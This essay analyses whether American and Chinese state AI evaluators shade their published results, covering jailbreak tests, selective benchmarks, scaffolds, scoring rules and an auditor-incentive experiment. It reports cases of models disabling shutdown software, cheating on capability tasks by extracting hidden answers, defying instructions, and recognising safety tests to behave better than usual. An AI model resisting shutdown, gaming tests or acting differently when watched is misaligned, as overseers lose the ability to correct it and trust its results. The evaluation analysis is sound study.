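Concordia's jailbreak results are the best evidence against the claim that Chinese evaluators are generally lenient towards Chinese models. The Beijing-based organisation found that two American model families resisted jailbreaks more reliably than any Chinese family. About two months earlier, CAISI had reported a wide gap between American models and DeepSeek. The tests differed, but American models did better in both. Concordia isn't a state body, however, so its candour doesn't prove that a ministry's institute would publish the same comparison. CAICT hasn't had to decide whether to publish one, because its published ratings cover only Chinese models.

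Shanghai AI Laboratory's result for R1-0528 looks harder to reconcile with CAISI's, but the two are compatible. The laboratory placed the model outside its red zone in July 2025, two months before CAISI reported that it answered nearly all malicious requests once jailbroken. The laboratory also placed the Claude and GPT models outside the red zone. Its red line marks a danger grave enough to halt development, and a model with poor refusals may still lack the ability to cause harm on that scale. However, a reader who saw only the zones would have missed the weakness that CAISI found.

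The choice of models deserves more suspicion than the grading. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models, yet none of them appears on either list. DeepSeek had two models in the 2025 tests and none in the 2026 update, even though CAISI considered its V3.1 the strongest Chinese model until Kimi K2 Thinking appeared. The text around the 2026 list still mentions DeepSeek, probably because the researchers reused an old paragraph, since it also mentions Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, which are missing from the list too. That doesn't explain why they left DeepSeek out.

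CAICT publishes unfavourable findings but often omits the detail needed to check or act on them. A hospital that reads that two coding models are high-risk can't avoid them unless it knows which they are. Readers also can't check the scoring behind a grade such as "medium risk" without the raw answers. CAISI keeps many of its safety questions private but names the models, so the developer at least knows what to investigate and others can test the models with their own questions.

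### What regulators can inspect, and what they only recommend

Chinese regulators have legal powers that CAISI lacks, since it works through voluntary agreements. China's Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect the training data, its labelling and the algorithms, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026. Companies must also put some services through a security assessment and file them with the authorities before launch.

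The assessment duty applies to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which shows how much China's controls on speech shaped the rules. Jia Kai explains in the Tsinghua policy brief *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* that a 2024 technical document describes what an assessment should cover but is not legally binding on companies. Foreign governments can see what inspectors learn only if Beijing decides to share it.

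The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is also guidance. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, drafted it under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). When TC260 released the previous version, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the committee China's most influential AI standards body.

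TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities. It cites reports of models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test. It also says that outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, and that users can remove those of open models. An American evaluator could agree with all of this. But the document also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, so readers have to separate its technical warnings from trade policy, as with Lutnick's statement on DeepSeek.

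Zhao noted that the framework asks developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories with access to the training process. China has not adopted that idea, and Zhao pointed out that American regulation doesn't require it either. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor whose interview ChinAI summarised, said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government.

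Officials describe a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, admitted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China had yet to establish routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. His admission deserves weight because it reflects poorly on the system his own agency oversees. The gap also means that a Chinese company's compliance with the rules is weak evidence that anyone has tested its model thoroughly.

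China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, The Standard reported, which would make part of the current advice compulsory. Open-weight models would still be hard to cover. Releasing a model's parameters may not count as offering a service to the public, Zhao said, so a developer that does only that could fall outside the inspection rules. DeepSeek and others also run public services, which regulators can reach. But once people have downloaded a model, neither the developer nor the regulator can easily control or withdraw the copies.

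## Why might a state evaluator shade its results, and how far should a reader discount them?

An institute's staff can shade a result without lying, by putting less effort into a test, leaving a model off the list or describing a middling score in alarming words. They may do so without an order from anyone. How tempted they are depends partly on what their government hopes to hear, and governments hope for several conflicting things.

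| What officials want | How they would like their own country's models to appear | How they would like the rival's models to appear |
|---|---|---|
| To sell models abroad | Safe and capable | Unsafe or inferior |
| To ban the rival's models at home | Safe enough to replace them | Dangerous |
| To boast | Far ahead | Weak |
| To win money for research or defence | Barely ahead | Strong |
| To protect their own banks and hospitals | As they really are | As they really are |

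### Exports, bans and budgets

CAISI has a stake in American companies' success as well as a duty to test their models. NIST describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government and as part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". In China, the scholar Di Dongsheng urged Beijing, in *China's AI Strategy*, to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. This was a scholar's proposal, not an official policy. But if Beijing followed it, a state institute that published a damning test of a leading Chinese model would undermine its own government's effort to promote Chinese AI abroad.

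Bans create a motive to find danger in the rival's models. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In the same report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China conceded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. They headed their first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative". A ban would give American developers time to build such a model. The security findings could still be right, but anyone who wants American companies to have that market also has a commercial reason to welcome them.

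On 1 August 2025, before CAISI had published anything about DeepSeek, a group of senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about "deeply troubling" reports that the company was helping China's military (Office of Senator Young, 2025). Lutnick therefore knew what some in Congress expected when CAISI published its evaluation two months later. The White House had already ordered such evaluations in July, so the letter doesn't explain why CAISI did the work, and it isn't evidence that anyone changed the results.

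A Chinese evaluator could face pressure to make the same model look either dangerous or safe. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, including AI models, to its list of prohibited or restricted exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who wanted to keep a model in China could use a finding that it was dangerous to justify restricting its export, while officials who wanted to spread it abroad would prefer a clean result.

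Budgets matter too, particularly to a small office. CAISI's successor receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and responsibility. The centre tests OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement, so after a harsh verdict it could lose both OpenAI's support in Washington and access to the company's next model. A Chinese official would be right to ask whether this has softened any results, though no published evidence shows that it has.

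Evaluators also face pressure from senior officials. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials behind the June order to stop publishing assessments, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Some officials saw a fight over who would control the testing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the administration would alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, while others thought working closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

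Washington does not always protect American companies, though. The administration has feuded with Anthropic, and the Commerce Department put export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer described that decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, in which CAISI's own tests seem to have mattered little. An American evaluator could feel pressure to treat one American company leniently and another harshly, so a foreign reader has to consider which company made a model as well as which country it comes from.

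### A rival both weak and threatening

American officials have described China's AI in both ways the table would predict. In June 2026, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) opened with recordings of Treasury Secretary Bessent saying China was "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The statements don't contradict each other, since a competitor can be well behind and still worth watching. But they create demand for two different test results, and an evaluator can satisfy one or the other with almost any score.

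Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the scores hardly matter to this debate. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard repeatedly that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could safely slow down, but nobody could say how big. Evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones for a year, yet people still talked of China as catching up or even winning. "Numbers are useful, but they don't drive decisions," Qian wrote. In Qian's account, the lead Americans want depends on how threatened they feel, and the Chinese advantages that threaten them are often weaker than they look.

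Qian concludes that people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities and single cases for the general pattern. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power doesn't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Famous researchers have gone home to run Chinese laboratories, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

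More recent figures fit this argument. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models might soon trail by up to nine months. The estimate in September, when the House committees warned of near-frontier Chinese models, was three to six months. However, the longer estimate is a projection, and the method behind one of the article's indexes had recently changed.

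Qian argues persuasively that the mood doesn't match the measurements, but is less persuasive about what the mood should be. A bank can't tell from a six- or nine-month American lead whether the trailing model can break into its network. Kimi K3 trailed the best American models but still completed a simulated network attack. Some of the fear Qian describes may be a reasonable response to what Chinese models can do, regardless of what American models can do.

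If readers in Washington are already afraid, they will do little to challenge an alarming report on a Chinese model and give little credit to a reassuring one. An institute then risks less by overstating a danger than by understating it. The same could happen in Beijing, where the state security minister has warned about American models that Shanghai AI Laboratory hasn't publicly tested.

### Reasons to be honest

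Governments are also exposed to flaws in the models they test, which gives them a reason to want accurate results. Chinese hospitals and ministries that run Chinese models would be the first to suffer if a Chinese institute missed a flaw, and the same is true of Americans who use American models. China's leaders have talked about the need for testing in these terms. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of their statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns on AI risk, includes a call to strengthen "detection and evaluation". Speeches are weak evidence of what institutes do, but China does have a real interest in finding flaws in the models it uses.

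That interest gives a state more reason to test honestly than to publish honestly. Hindustan Times reported that when officials stopped CAISI's public reports, its staff kept evaluating models and briefing other agencies. A government can know the truth about its own models and give foreigners a milder version or none. A foreign ministry therefore can't assume that the results it reads are accurate just because the rival needs accurate results.

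Staff who object to distortion can also talk to reporters. Much of what is known about the pressure on CAISI comes from current and former officials who did so anonymously, and an administration that rewrote a finding would risk being exposed in the same way. Chinese officials face less of that risk because the state controls the press. This gives an American result only a modest advantage in credibility, since leaks tend to come months after the decision they would have informed.

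Some actions are more convincing than statements because they harm the interests of whoever takes them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's parameters because of its hacking ability, and a company that depends on open releases loses users when it delays one. But a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's power. People said the same of Anthropic when it restricted Mythos.

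### What each capital says about the other

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University's centre for security and strategy, wrote that Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models and cannot separate it from those companies' interests. Washington finds little reassurance in Chinese promises of openness and safety that no outsider has verified, "however sincere" they may be, and each government's position hardens the other's.

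Dong's main example is Mythos. American institutions largely wrote the standards used to judge it a frontier danger, and American companies built the products those standards describe. Anthropic at first let only selected institutions use the model. Dong argues that access depended more on geopolitical camp than on safety record, and that terms such as "responsible scaling" now also serve as tools of industrial policy that shield some companies and give export controls "a respectable name".

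The complaint's weakest claim is that outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer or an institute did the testing. In its published safety document for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic credits several of the listed vulnerabilities to the British institute, as Transformer noted. The complaint about access is stronger. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for its choice of partners, but a Chinese institute that was not a partner could not check those reasons. Dong is also easier on Beijing than on Washington. The essay has no Chinese counterpart to the Mythos example, although CAICT's unnamed models would have provided one.

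Dong accepts that frontier models pose real risks in hacking, biology and chemistry. But people can use the same words to describe a real risk or to shut out a competitor, Dong argues, so a listener can't tell which purpose the speaker has. Anyone who reads a rival's test faces the same problem.

### An experiment on who pays the tester

Nobody has run an experiment on how incentives affect AI institutes' test results, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran one on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and send the readings to the state regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards. The regulator could strike off auditors who cheated, and an auditor could not serve the same factory for more than three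 years in a row.

The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories in a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more. The other factories carried on as before, and towards the end of the study the researchers sent engineers to a sample of them too, without warning the auditors.

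Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of factories over the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, while the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors placed 73% of the readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. They often charged less for an audit than honest measurement would have cost, which suggests that some never took the readings.

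The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the factory wasn't paying them. Factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest cuts among the dirtiest. Some cheating survived, since auditors under the new system still reported more readings just below the limit than the engineers found. Duflo and colleagues made all the changes at once, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the payments and how much from the repeat visits.

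The behaviour of the firms that worked under both systems matters most for AI testing, because it shows that competent people can report differently when their employer wants something different. A reader therefore can't settle the question of bias by pointing to the quality of an institute's staff, even though CAISI employs some of Washington's best technical people and Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers publish detailed work.

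Much of the remedy doesn't carry over. Gujarat's regulator had power over both the factories and the auditors, but no authority above Washington and Beijing could assign testers, pay them from a common pool or disqualify them. The engineers could go back to the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks, while a foreign institute needs permission to test a closed model. Everyone also accepts the particulate limit, but the two governments haven't agreed how much help with a virus counts as dangerous.

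The size of the effect doesn't carry over either. The auditors sold favourable reports to clients who could take their business elsewhere. State evaluators draw salaries instead, which may make them more honest, but they answer to ministers who can replace them. The auditors were also under pressure in only one direction, while a state evaluator may face pressure in more than one, as the earlier table shows. Duflo and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to other industries or countries. The experiment is good evidence that incentives can corrupt routine measurement on a large scale, but it isn't evidence that any AI institute has falsified 29% of its results.

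### How much a biased verdict can still tell a reader

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't check. If an institute would announce "safe" whatever it had found, the announcement shouldn't change a reader's beliefs. Cheap talk becomes more useful as the two sides' interests converge. Neither government wants a terrorist to build a pathogen with an AI model, so a private warning about that danger could be believable even without evidence.

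Disclosure works differently, because the sender shows something the reader can check, such as the transcripts of a test. Suppose several institutes each hold a file of transcripts, and the one with the best file publishes it. Readers then suspect that the remaining files are worse, which gives the institute with the next-best file a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst files remain unpublished. In theory, a sceptical reader can therefore treat a failure to publish as a sign of bad results.

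The theory fails when the silent party has an innocent reason to withhold information, and states nearly always have one. In November 2026 the White House's cyber office declined to release key documents about its voluntary framework for AI testing, despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials in Beijing can't tell whether the documents contain something embarrassing or the office withheld them out of habit. American readers likewise can't tell why CAICT didn't name the models it rated high-risk.

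A statement against interest is one that hurts the speaker if people believe it. Courts and historians give such statements extra weight because the speaker had a reason to keep quiet. To illustrate how much weight they deserve with invented numbers, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, or 200 in every 1,000 models like it.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a strict tester passes 10% of the dangerous models and 95% of the safe ones. It then passes 780 models, of which 20 are dangerous. A "safe" verdict therefore lowers the reader's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 3%.

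A protective tester, which wants to help its country's companies, passes 80% of the dangerous models and 98% of the safe ones. Out of 200 dangerous models and 800 safe ones, it declares 160 dangerous models and 784 safe ones "safe", so a "safe" result lowers the reader's estimate that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 17%. It calls the remaining 40 dangerous models and 16 safe ones "dangerous", so a "dangerous" result raises the estimate to about 71%.

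A hostile tester may instead be too quick to call a rival's models dangerous. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the tester condemns 98% of the dangerous ones and 80% of the safe ones. A "dangerous" verdict then raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 23%. A "safe" verdict lowers it to about 2%, because the tester clears only 4 dangerous models and 160 safe ones.

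| Invented tester | Risk after "safe" | Risk after "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3% | 82% |
| Protective, judging its own side | 17% | 71% |
| Hostile, judging a rival | 2% | 23% |
| One that passes everything | 20% | Never says it |

The right discount depends on both the tester's bias and its verdict, so applying one flat discount to everything a rival's institute publishes would be a mistake. The hostile tester's "safe" is as strong as the strict tester's, but its "dangerous" is almost no evidence at all. An admission of danger is not automatically better evidence than the same verdict from a neutral party. In this example, the strict tester's "dangerous" is stronger than the protective tester's, because the protective tester catches so few dangerous models that its occasional false alarms make up a larger share of its warnings. If the protective tester condemned only 0.5% of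 safe models instead of 2%, its warning would raise the estimate to about 91%.

Readers seldom know whether a tester is strict or protective. If the reader thinks an institute judging its own country's model is equally likely to be either, a "safe" verdict lowers the estimated chance that the model is dangerous to about 10%, and a "dangerous" verdict raises it to about 80%. Doubt about the institute's motives therefore matters a lot for a "safe" verdict and hardly at all for a "dangerous" one.

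In real reports, it is hard to tell which findings go against the tester's interest. CAISI's high ranking of GLM-5.2 looks like a concession, but it also helps people who want money to compete with China. The finding that Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on its targets partly clears a Chinese model, but it also lets Americans boast. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models is a better example of a finding against interest, because it helps neither people who want to ban the model nor people who want to call it inferior. CAICT's high-risk ratings embarrass Chinese companies, but a body that argues testing is necessary also has to find problems occasionally.

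A reader can learn more from a tester's record than from guessing at its motives. With the invented figures, a strict tester would call about 22% of models dangerous and a protective one about 6%. If an institute had judged 20 of its own country's models and passed them all, that result would be about 45 times as likely from the protective tester as from the strict one. CAICT's published grades, many of them harsh, give a foreign reader the start of such a record, but no public tally shows how many of CAISI's evaluations of American models found a serious danger.

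## How can a test mislead without any false number?

Before testers publish a score, they choose the questions, the instructions, the tools, the version of the model and the way to count successes. Testers can defend most of these choices, and several can change a score by more than the difference between two rival models. Honest testers have to make these choices too, so a surprising score does not prove bad faith.

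### Which tests, and compared with what

In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek and CAISI gave different impressions of V4 Pro's capability, though no one has shown that either published a false figure. CAISI noted that on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. On CAISI's own suite, it looked similar to GPT-5, then eight months old.

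A tester can mislead by choosing which accurate scores to publish. In CAISI's score table, V4 Pro averages 90.6% on the five science and mathematics benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 averages 88.8%. On the other four, which cover hacking, software engineering and abstract puzzles, V4 Pro averages 49% and Opus 4.6 averages 62%. Publishing only one group would therefore change which model appears stronger. The second group better measures the gap between the models, because both are so close to full marks in mathematics that their scores have little room to differ.

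Other estimates fall in between. DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Britain's AISI tested V4 Pro on 70 hacking tasks and found it level with Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

The choice of comparison model matters just as much for price. To choose an American model to compare with V4 Pro, CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a short piece of text, the unit by which developers charge). That left only GPT-5.4 mini, so CAISI's finding that V4 Pro costs less than "other models of similar capability" is based on a comparison with only one model.

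CAISI also had to drop two of its nine benchmarks. It could not yet calculate costs for a software test that gives partial marks, and technical problems had spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run on the abstract puzzles. On the remaining seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini. These figures cover only tasks both models solved, so they exclude the cost of tasks that either model failed. Each model solved about 32% of the hacking tasks, so at most about a third of those tasks could count toward the cost comparison.

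The filter put DeepSeek at a disadvantage by removing the expensive American models, so V4 Pro was compared with the cheapest capable one. A tester who chose GPT-5.5 instead would probably have reported larger savings. A tester who wanted V4 Pro to look expensive could have picked tasks with a lot of new input text, for which DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens and OpenAI charged $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini.

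### Prompt, tools and budget

The Z.ai prompt that added 5 to 10% to GLM-5.2's mathematics scores in CAISI's tests is only an instruction to explain the answer, state it exactly and give a confidence percentage. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three mathematics benchmarks and beat V4 Pro on two of them. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have come last of the five models in CAISI's table on all three. The prompt might have raised V4 Pro's scores too, but CAISI apparently did not retest that model with it, because V4 Pro's scores match those CAISI published in May.

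One instruction can change the result even more in a behaviour test. When Fangcun AI warned DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash that a shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun also told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. A friendly institute could publish only the 2%, and a hostile one only the 39%. Fangcun published both, so users can see that the instruction is worth adding.

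A difference in tools produced one of the widest score gaps of 2026. An AI agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral scaffold, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported, and rival developers could not use the scaffold behind the higher figure. The 99.9% may be a fair guide to what the model can do with OpenAI's help, but it is useless for ranking the model against a Chinese one that ran on the neutral scaffold.

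Scaffolds don't always matter this much. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer ran one version of its model in three scaffolds and got similar scores on a programming test that the model had nearly mastered. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of six leading models, with 62,808 observations, in which the scaffold had little effect on safety scores when the test format stayed the same. Someone who blames a bad safety score on the scaffold should therefore have to show that a different scaffold changes the score.

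Token budgets limit how long a model can keep trying. CAISI allowed up to a million tokens per task on two of its benchmarks and up to half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test. It counted each token a model read as a fraction of a token the model wrote. CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget. AISI gave models five attempts at each hacking task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

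Readers can learn little from a published reasoning limit unless the tester also reports how much of it the model used. *ReasonLab* (2026) reports experiments with multiple-choice questions in which an eightfold increase in the reasoning budget added only 0.48 to 2.10 percentage points. At the medium setting, the models used 7 to 20% of their allowance. Switching reasoning on had a larger but uneven effect, adding 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. A tester who switched it off for both would be treating them identically, but would lower GPT-5.4's score by six times as many points as Claude Sonnet 4's.

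Weak elicitation is also common among researchers who are under no government pressure. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an audit of 4,766 papers, which found that the typical published evaluation was well behind what the best models could do at the time. A low score from a rival's institute may also be the result of ordinary weak elicitation.

### The version and its safeguards

CAISI tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its customers. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, which kept Z.ai from seeing the questions or changing the model during the test. But this also meant that CAISI did not measure the effect of any filters in Z.ai's service.

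CAISI could reach the American models only through online services, where filters might block a hacking test before the model had shown its ability. For the capability tests, CAISI therefore used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these system-level safeguards disabled, but it left on the refusals that developers had trained into the models. For the safeguard tests, it used public versions of the American models with the filters on.

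Both settings suit their purpose, but a reader can easily combine the results wrongly. The three American models scored between 38% and 57% on CAISI's exploit benchmark, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The public could download GLM-5.2 as tested but could not use the American models in that form. The scores are good evidence of an American lead in ability, but they don't show which model would help a criminal most today, and that ranking could be different.

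The comparison also has a gap on the Chinese side. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, although anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The centre acknowledged this and described its misuse results as a lower bound.

British testers make a similar choice. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The institute had tested the model without the public version's guardrails, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI still called the results the model's minimum capabilities. A foreign bank that wants to know what ordinary users could do with the model would need a second test with the guardrails on.

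### How testers count a success

METR (2026), an American non-profit, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. The same runs gave three very different estimates of the model's time horizon, depending on how METR treated the cases where the model cheated. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

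| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. After discarding the cheating, METR had no data for several of the long tasks, which were already scarce. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

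How to score cheating depends on what the reader is worried about. A company that wants working software should count it as failure. A security official may care more that the model found and exploited a flaw in the test, which the standard rule records as a lack of ability. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. It concluded, partly from other scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

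METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post. METR said the review changed no conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. A reader in Beijing would have reason to care about that right even if OpenAI never used it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warned that the abilities METR tracks were also becoming harder to measure.

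The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, repeatedly got correct answers by reproducing code from memory after testers had told it not to. Irregular warned that a test that records only success would not detect this, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The firm also credited the model with three of 13 attack scenarios because it had completed each "at least once". A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five scores 20% if testers average the attempts and 100% if one success is enough. Counting a single success makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying, while averaging makes sense for a customer who needs reliable work.

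### Which runs the reader sees

Suppose an institute runs the same test ten times on the same model and publishes the best score. Each run has a standard error of 2 points, meaning that chance typically moves the score about 2 points above or below the true score. CAISI gave roughly this uncertainty for GLM-5.2 on SWE-Bench Verified, which has 489 problems. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 3 points, too high.

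| Equal runs | Average overstatement if only the best appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

If an institute published only its best run, a model whose true score is 70% would appear to score 73%. An institute that wanted to hide a dangerous ability could publish its worst run and report 67%. The distortion would usually be smaller if every run used the same questions, because scores vary less than they do with fresh questions. It grows when the runs also differ in prompt or scaffold, because the institute can then exploit differences in scores that are real as well as those due to chance.

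This kind of selection happened on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let developers test several private variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

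To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

Arena, as the site now calls itself, replied that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Arena objected more convincingly that the result of the researchers' simulation depended on a spread they had chosen. The researchers also described the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena estimated the gain at 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

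If the margins of error on the two identical copies are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would start out about 20 points too high. This rough estimate is more than Arena conceded and much less than the gain in the simulation. Meta's variants were presumably not identical, so some of its gain from choosing the best one would have been real.

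Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, a model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants an early public score must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The site also publishes a list of retired models. But developers may still test several variants privately and withdraw them, and only they receive the results. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and cap the number of variants. New votes remove most of the luck from the final score, but readers still can't see how many variants the developer tested first.

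CAISI's hijacking test shows how to report a "best of" result fairly. For each model, the centre chose the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured its success on a separate set, so lucky results on the first set did not inflate the measured rate. CAISI also picked the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model but described no separate set of requests for that test. If it used the same requests to choose the jailbreak and to measure its success, its jailbreak rates are somewhat too high for every model.

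Companies can also leave out whole tests. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models had results published by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests without publishing them. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers, so we can't conclude from its review that Chinese companies disclose less. Leading American developers do, however, publish safety reports for some major releases.

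### Models that recognise a test

Even a tester who makes every choice well may get a misleading result if the model can tell that it is in a test and behaves better than usual. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, put the rate of such "evaluation awareness" at 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The American model Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, nearly 80%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had been near zero only months earlier. Evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results from American and Chinese institutes alike.

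### What testers would have to disclose

Most of these choices become visible if the tester adds a few lines to its report.

| Choice | Disclosure that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The full list, with the date the tester fixed it, and scores on the developer's preferred tests |
| Prompt | The exact wording, and the score without any special prompt |
| Tools | The scaffold and its version, and a score on a neutral one |
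| Budget | The limit, the tokens the model used and the number of attempts |
| Model version | A code that identifies the exact file, or the developer's written confirmation for a closed model |
| Safeguards | Which were on in each test, and results both ways where possible |
| Comparison model | The selection rule, and the result against the next-best candidate |
| Scoring | Results under each plausible rule, with sample transcripts |
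| Runs | The number of runs, including abandoned ones, and their average |

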